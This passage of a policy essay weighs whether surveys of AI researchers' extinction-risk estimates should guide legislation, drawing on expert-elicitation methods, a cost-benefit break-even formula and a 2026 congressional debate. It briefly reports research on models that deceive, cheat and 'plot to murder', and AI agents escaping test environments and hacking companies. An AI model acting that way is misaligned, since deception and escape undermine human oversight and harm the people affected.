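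In effect, Schumer ran a small survey with hand-picked respondents, no agreed definition and no published results. The 2022 AI Impacts survey had faults, but it was better and came more than a year earlier. Still, his question shows that a senior legislator wanted to know how widely such estimates varied.

Test results and incidents are the best evidence of the four for what AI systems can already do, because other people can repeat a test or investigate an incident. Sherman's office cites research in Nature on models capable of deception, cheating and "even plotting to murder". But someone still has to judge how likely such behavior is to end in extinction, which is what survey respondents are asked to do.

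### Should lawmakers give the figures any weight?

Surveys are useful partly because they reach people whom no committee would invite. Thousands of little-known researchers have answered the AI Impacts questions, and their answers make it hard to claim that only a few eccentrics worry about extinction. According to the Washington Examiner, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, has made a modest version of this point, saying that most researchers don't find an AI catastrophe strongly implausible. That claim holds even if the 5% median is badly wrong as a forecast.

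Surveys also show how widely opinion varies and how many respondents saw no danger at all, which the phrase "experts disagree" can't convey.

The main objection is that AI researchers have no proven skill at this kind of forecast. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that experts often forecast poorly and that their respondents have no special skill at forecasting. Extinction would also depend on matters outside AI research that few respondents study, such as how governments and armies react to a crisis.

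Expert elicitation is a careful procedure for obtaining specialists' probability estimates. M. Granger Morgan, an engineer who has used it to collect judgements on climate change and air pollution for policymakers, warns in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy* (2014) that some subjects have knowledgeable people but nobody whose knowledge is a sound basis for prediction. Human extinction caused by AI could well be one of those subjects.

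Morgan also sets much higher standards for elicitation than an online questionnaire meets. In a thorough elicitation, the organisers spend months preparing questions, interview each expert at length, and press for reasons why an estimate might be wrong. AI Impacts asked respondents for about 15 minutes of their time. Morgan regards elicitation as a supplement to research, for use when a decision can't wait for better evidence.

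Supporters can reply that many AI decisions can't wait, and that lawmakers who ignore surveys still rely on the judgement of whichever experts testify. Hinton and Amodei have no proven record of forecasting extinction either.

The statistician Roger Cooke developed a method that offers a partial remedy. Experts first answer questions from their own field whose true answers the organisers know or will soon learn, and those who do well count for more in the final result. The AI Impacts surveys already include dozens of milestones that AI either reaches by a given date or doesn't, so researchers could check whether the more accurate respondents were more or less worried about extinction. Accuracy about milestones such as poker or laundry might not carry over to extinction, but weighting answers by accuracy would be better than weighting them equally.

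Critics also object that a number makes a guess look like a measurement. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says "there's no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity", and people mean different things by "doom". Listeners who hear "5%" in a speech may treat it like a 5% from a medical trial.

Morgan responds to this type of objection by arguing that using words instead of numbers is worse. When he asked members of a US Environmental Protection Agency advisory committee to put numbers on "likely" and "not likely" in a discussion of cancer risk, their answers differed by factors of thousands and the two terms overlapped. Using only the words would have hidden that disagreement. The better remedy for false precision is to publish the spread of answers along with the median. Morgan is wary of averaging the answers of experts who hold very different views, and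 suggests first checking whether their differences would change the decision.

According to Scientific American, some critics have a more political worry, which is that speculative scenarios distract from discrimination, threats to privacy and other harms that AI already causes. A percentage can add to the distraction by giving extinction a memorable number that other risks lack. But the same survey also asked about nearer dangers, which legislators choose to leave out when they quote only the extinction figure. At least 70% of respondents were concerned about fake images that manipulate the public, according to the Washington Examiner.

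### When the exact figure matters

Supporters often say that even a risk of a few per cent justifies precaution, but whether it does depends on the cost of the precaution. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe, L the loss it would cause, c the cost of the precaution, and e the share of the risk that the precaution removes. The precaution is worth paying for when p × e × L is greater than c, so the break-even probability is c / (e × L).

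A precaution that costs 0.1% of the loss it would fully prevent breaks even if the probability of that loss is 0.1%. At probabilities of 1%, 5% and 10%, the expected benefit is 10, 50 and 100 times the cost, so legislators who disagree about which of these estimates is right can still vote the same way. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100 would also be high enough to justify the precaution.

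Other precautions are less clear-cut.

| Cost as a share of the loss | Share of the risk removed | Break-even probability | At 1% | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | All | 0.1% | Worth it | Worth it | Worth it |
| 0.1% | One twentieth | 2% | Not worth it | Worth it | Worth it |
| 7% | All | 7% | Not worth it | Not worth it | Worth it |
| 7% | Half | 14% | Not worth it | Not worth it | Not worth it |

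Sherman's research program and Lieu's rule on nuclear launches have small enough downsides to resemble the first two rows. A long moratorium on advanced AI could be closer to the last two, because it would delay new medicines and economic growth as well as dangerous systems. The percentages are invented, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how the harm from a moratorium would compare with the harm from a catastrophe.

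In the third row, the decision depends on whether the right figure is 5% or 10%. Those are the medians for two of the 2023 extinction questions, and both could have been 5% if a handful of respondents had answered differently. Governments should not let an expensive policy depend on so few answers.

The argument also depends on when the risk would occur. If a 5% risk were spread evenly over a century, a precaution that worked for only ten years could remove at most 0.5 percentage points of it. A precaution costing 0.1% of the loss would still be worthwhile, but one costing 1% would not, even though 1% is well below 5%.

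The formula also explains Markham's position. If a one-sided moratorium allowed a more dangerous state to build superintelligence first, it could increase the total risk, in which case e would be negative. No probability of catastrophe could then justify the moratorium. A higher estimate of the danger from superintelligence would strengthen the case against it, so Markham could accept Strasburger's number and still reject his conclusion.

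Surveys become irrelevant if L is so vast that almost any precaution passes at almost any probability. Some people would argue that extinction is such a loss, because it would also prevent every future generation from existing. Most governments rightly don't reason this way about other dangers, because it would commit them to enormous spending on any scenario that nobody could rule out.

Even the case for the cheap precaution depends on the survey being roughly right. If the true risk were one in a million, a precaution costing 0.1% of the loss would cost a thousand times what it was worth.

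### The pacing debate of autumn 2026

In September 2026, how fast companies should develop AI suddenly became an urgent question in Washington. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The warning drew more than 110 million views on X, according to Axios. Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed and put the chance of extinction within ten years at over 10%.

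BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) attributes lawmakers' growing demands for regulation to warnings from two Anthropic researchers. One House Democrat told Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency." Common Dreams reported that Sanders emphasized that "the very people building this technology" had admitted the danger, while Representative Greg Casar called it an emergency and demanded hearings. They treated the warnings as an admission, as Russell had treated developers' estimates in 2025.

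According to Care2's petition to senators, *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, Amodei then called on the whole industry to slow down, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him within days. The title attributes Hubinger's personal estimate to "insiders" in general and drops the word "over". Newspapers and campaigners had done something similar with the 2022 survey, but this time readers had no published answers to check the claim against.

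The estimates in this coverage were also for different outcomes. Hubinger's was for extinction, but Amodei had told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most people survive. According to the same article, people inside an AI lab can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders take it as a safety warning.

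One survey featured in the campaign for new federal law, but it polled voters, not AI researchers. Common Dreams reported that Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar proposal, and 68% supported it.

Lawmakers had a reasonable excuse for ignoring the AI Impacts surveys. The latest published results dated from October 2023, almost three years earlier, and the respondents had not seen AI agents break out of a test environment or hack other companies. Hubinger, who leads a safety team at a frontier laboratory, was describing the technology of 2026. Congress could have used up-to-date answers from a few thousand researchers to check whether Hubinger's estimate was typical, but nobody had published any.

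Hubinger's figure added urgency to the debate, but it can't have prompted the most ambitious bill. Sanders and Casar announced their plan to ban superintelligence on 3 September, five days before Coxon's resignation became public. The value of such a costly measure depends heavily on the probability of catastrophe, but they argued for it without citing an estimate of that probability.
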